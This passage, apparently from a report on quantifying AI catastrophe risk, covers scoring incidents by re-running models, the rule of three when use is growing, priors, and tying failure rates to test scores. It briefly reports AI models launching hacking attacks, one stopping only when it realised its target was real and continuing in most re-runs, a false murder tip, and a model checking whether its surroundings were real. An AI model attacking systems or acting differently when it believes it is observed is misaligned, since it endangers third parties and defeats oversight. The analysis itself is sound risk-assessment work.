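These rates describe different situations. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million logs showed signs of internet access, so in most of the others Claude probably had no opportunity to attack a real system. None of the three rates applies to ordinary use, where people seldom ask Claude to hack anything and the safeguards are on.

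### Scoring how close each case came

Nuclear regulators score a reactor fault by the chance that it would have led to core damage. To score AI incidents the same way, analysts would have to estimate each one's chance of becoming serious. They can measure part of that chance by re-running the model from a point in the incident, whereas engineers can't replay a real reactor fault. Anthropic re-ran its models from chosen points in the hacking incidents. One internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but in most of the re-runs it carried on. Its decision to stop may have been luck, so the incident should get a higher score than its outcome suggests.

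Suppose an attack continues in 60 of 100 re-runs. If a continued attack has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a critical system, such as a hospital's, and a 1 in 50 chance of causing serious harm there, the incident scores 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 6 in 10,000. Only the first number comes from the re-runs. The others depend on the target's defences and on how quickly people respond, so analysts would need an event tree to estimate them. For the false murder tip, the tree would include the chance that the tip gets past the spam filter and the chance that a detective acts on it.

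Scoring would also require a steady supply of cases, including failures that someone caught in time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* cites aviation as a model because the industry has a mature system for confidential reports. Even with such a supply, a score for serious harm to one person wouldn't apply to a catastrophe.

### How growing use cancels out safe years

Even a complete record would mostly describe systems that developers have since replaced. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. They expect models based on past losses to lag behind.

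To see how much growth matters, suppose that every use of AI carries the same tiny risk of catastrophe and that use doubles each year. However long the record is, the coming year will then see slightly more use than all earlier years together. For example, if the first year counts as one unit of use, the first four years total 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the fifth year will have 16. The rule of three puts an upper limit of 3 on the expected number of catastrophes over all past use, so the limit for the coming year alone is slightly more than 3.

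| Years without a catastrophe | Upper bound for the coming year, steady use | Upper bound for the coming year, use doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3.0 |

Each safe year does halve the upper bound on the risk *per use*, but the doubling of use cancels this out.

Bayesian estimates have the same problem. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year stays at about 50% however many safe years have passed. With the Jeffreys prior it stays at about 29%. Neither forecast is sensible. If the chance were 50% every year, ten safe years in a row would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance, so seeing them would be a good reason to abandon the uniform prior.

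According to Trout and colleagues' index, use has grown much faster than this. With 4.5-fold growth each year, all past use adds up to only 29% of the coming year's use. But incidents only doubled each year, because the number of incidents per use fell. If the risk of catastrophe grew in proportion to the number of incidents, the example would be about right.

The risk of catastrophe might not follow incidents at all, because some catastrophes require abilities that older systems lacked. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system. The years before 2026 are irrelevant to the rate of a catastrophe that requires this ability, and eight months without one give an upper bound of 3 ÷ (8/12), or 4.5 a year.

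### Tying the rate to ability instead of the calendar

Analysts can keep using old data by relating risk to what AI systems can do instead of to the date. Hydrologists can similarly relate the flood rate to paved area instead of assuming that the rate stays the same as a town grows. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use scores from performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data" when setting prices. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model also relates damage to benchmark results, though experts supplied the relationship.

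In its simplest form, the relationship could be

ln(failures per use) = α + β × test score.

If systems that scored 100, 110 and 120 failed 8, 4 and 2 times per million uses, analysts would predict one failure per million for a system that scores 130. The old systems' records remain useful because they help to estimate the slope β. But the most advanced new system usually scores higher than any system in the data, so the prediction is another extrapolation beyond the record. It fails if a new ability makes a different kind of accident possible.

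How often a system fails also depends on more than its ability. Anthropic's internal research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5 but put far more effort into checking whether its surroundings were real. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar ability and age. The results differed greatly, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed.

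In Wang's study, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of the questions, but for each extra point of severity, errors became about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. An insurer who looked only at accuracy would have treated the two as equally risky, even though DeepSeek's errors were more likely to be severe.

Analysts could add measures of behaviour and safeguards to the formula, but each measure needs its own slope. Each model provides only one data point for fitting these slopes, however many people use it, and developers also change the safeguards.

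Testing each new model directly avoids the need for an old record. Developers can repeat Jones and colleagues' test for every release, and the researchers suggest continuing it during use, on real queries. These measurements stay current as models change, but they give the rate of dangerous answers or actions, not the rate of catastrophes. To estimate the latter, analysts would also need to know how often someone acts on a dangerous answer and how often the defences outside the model fail.
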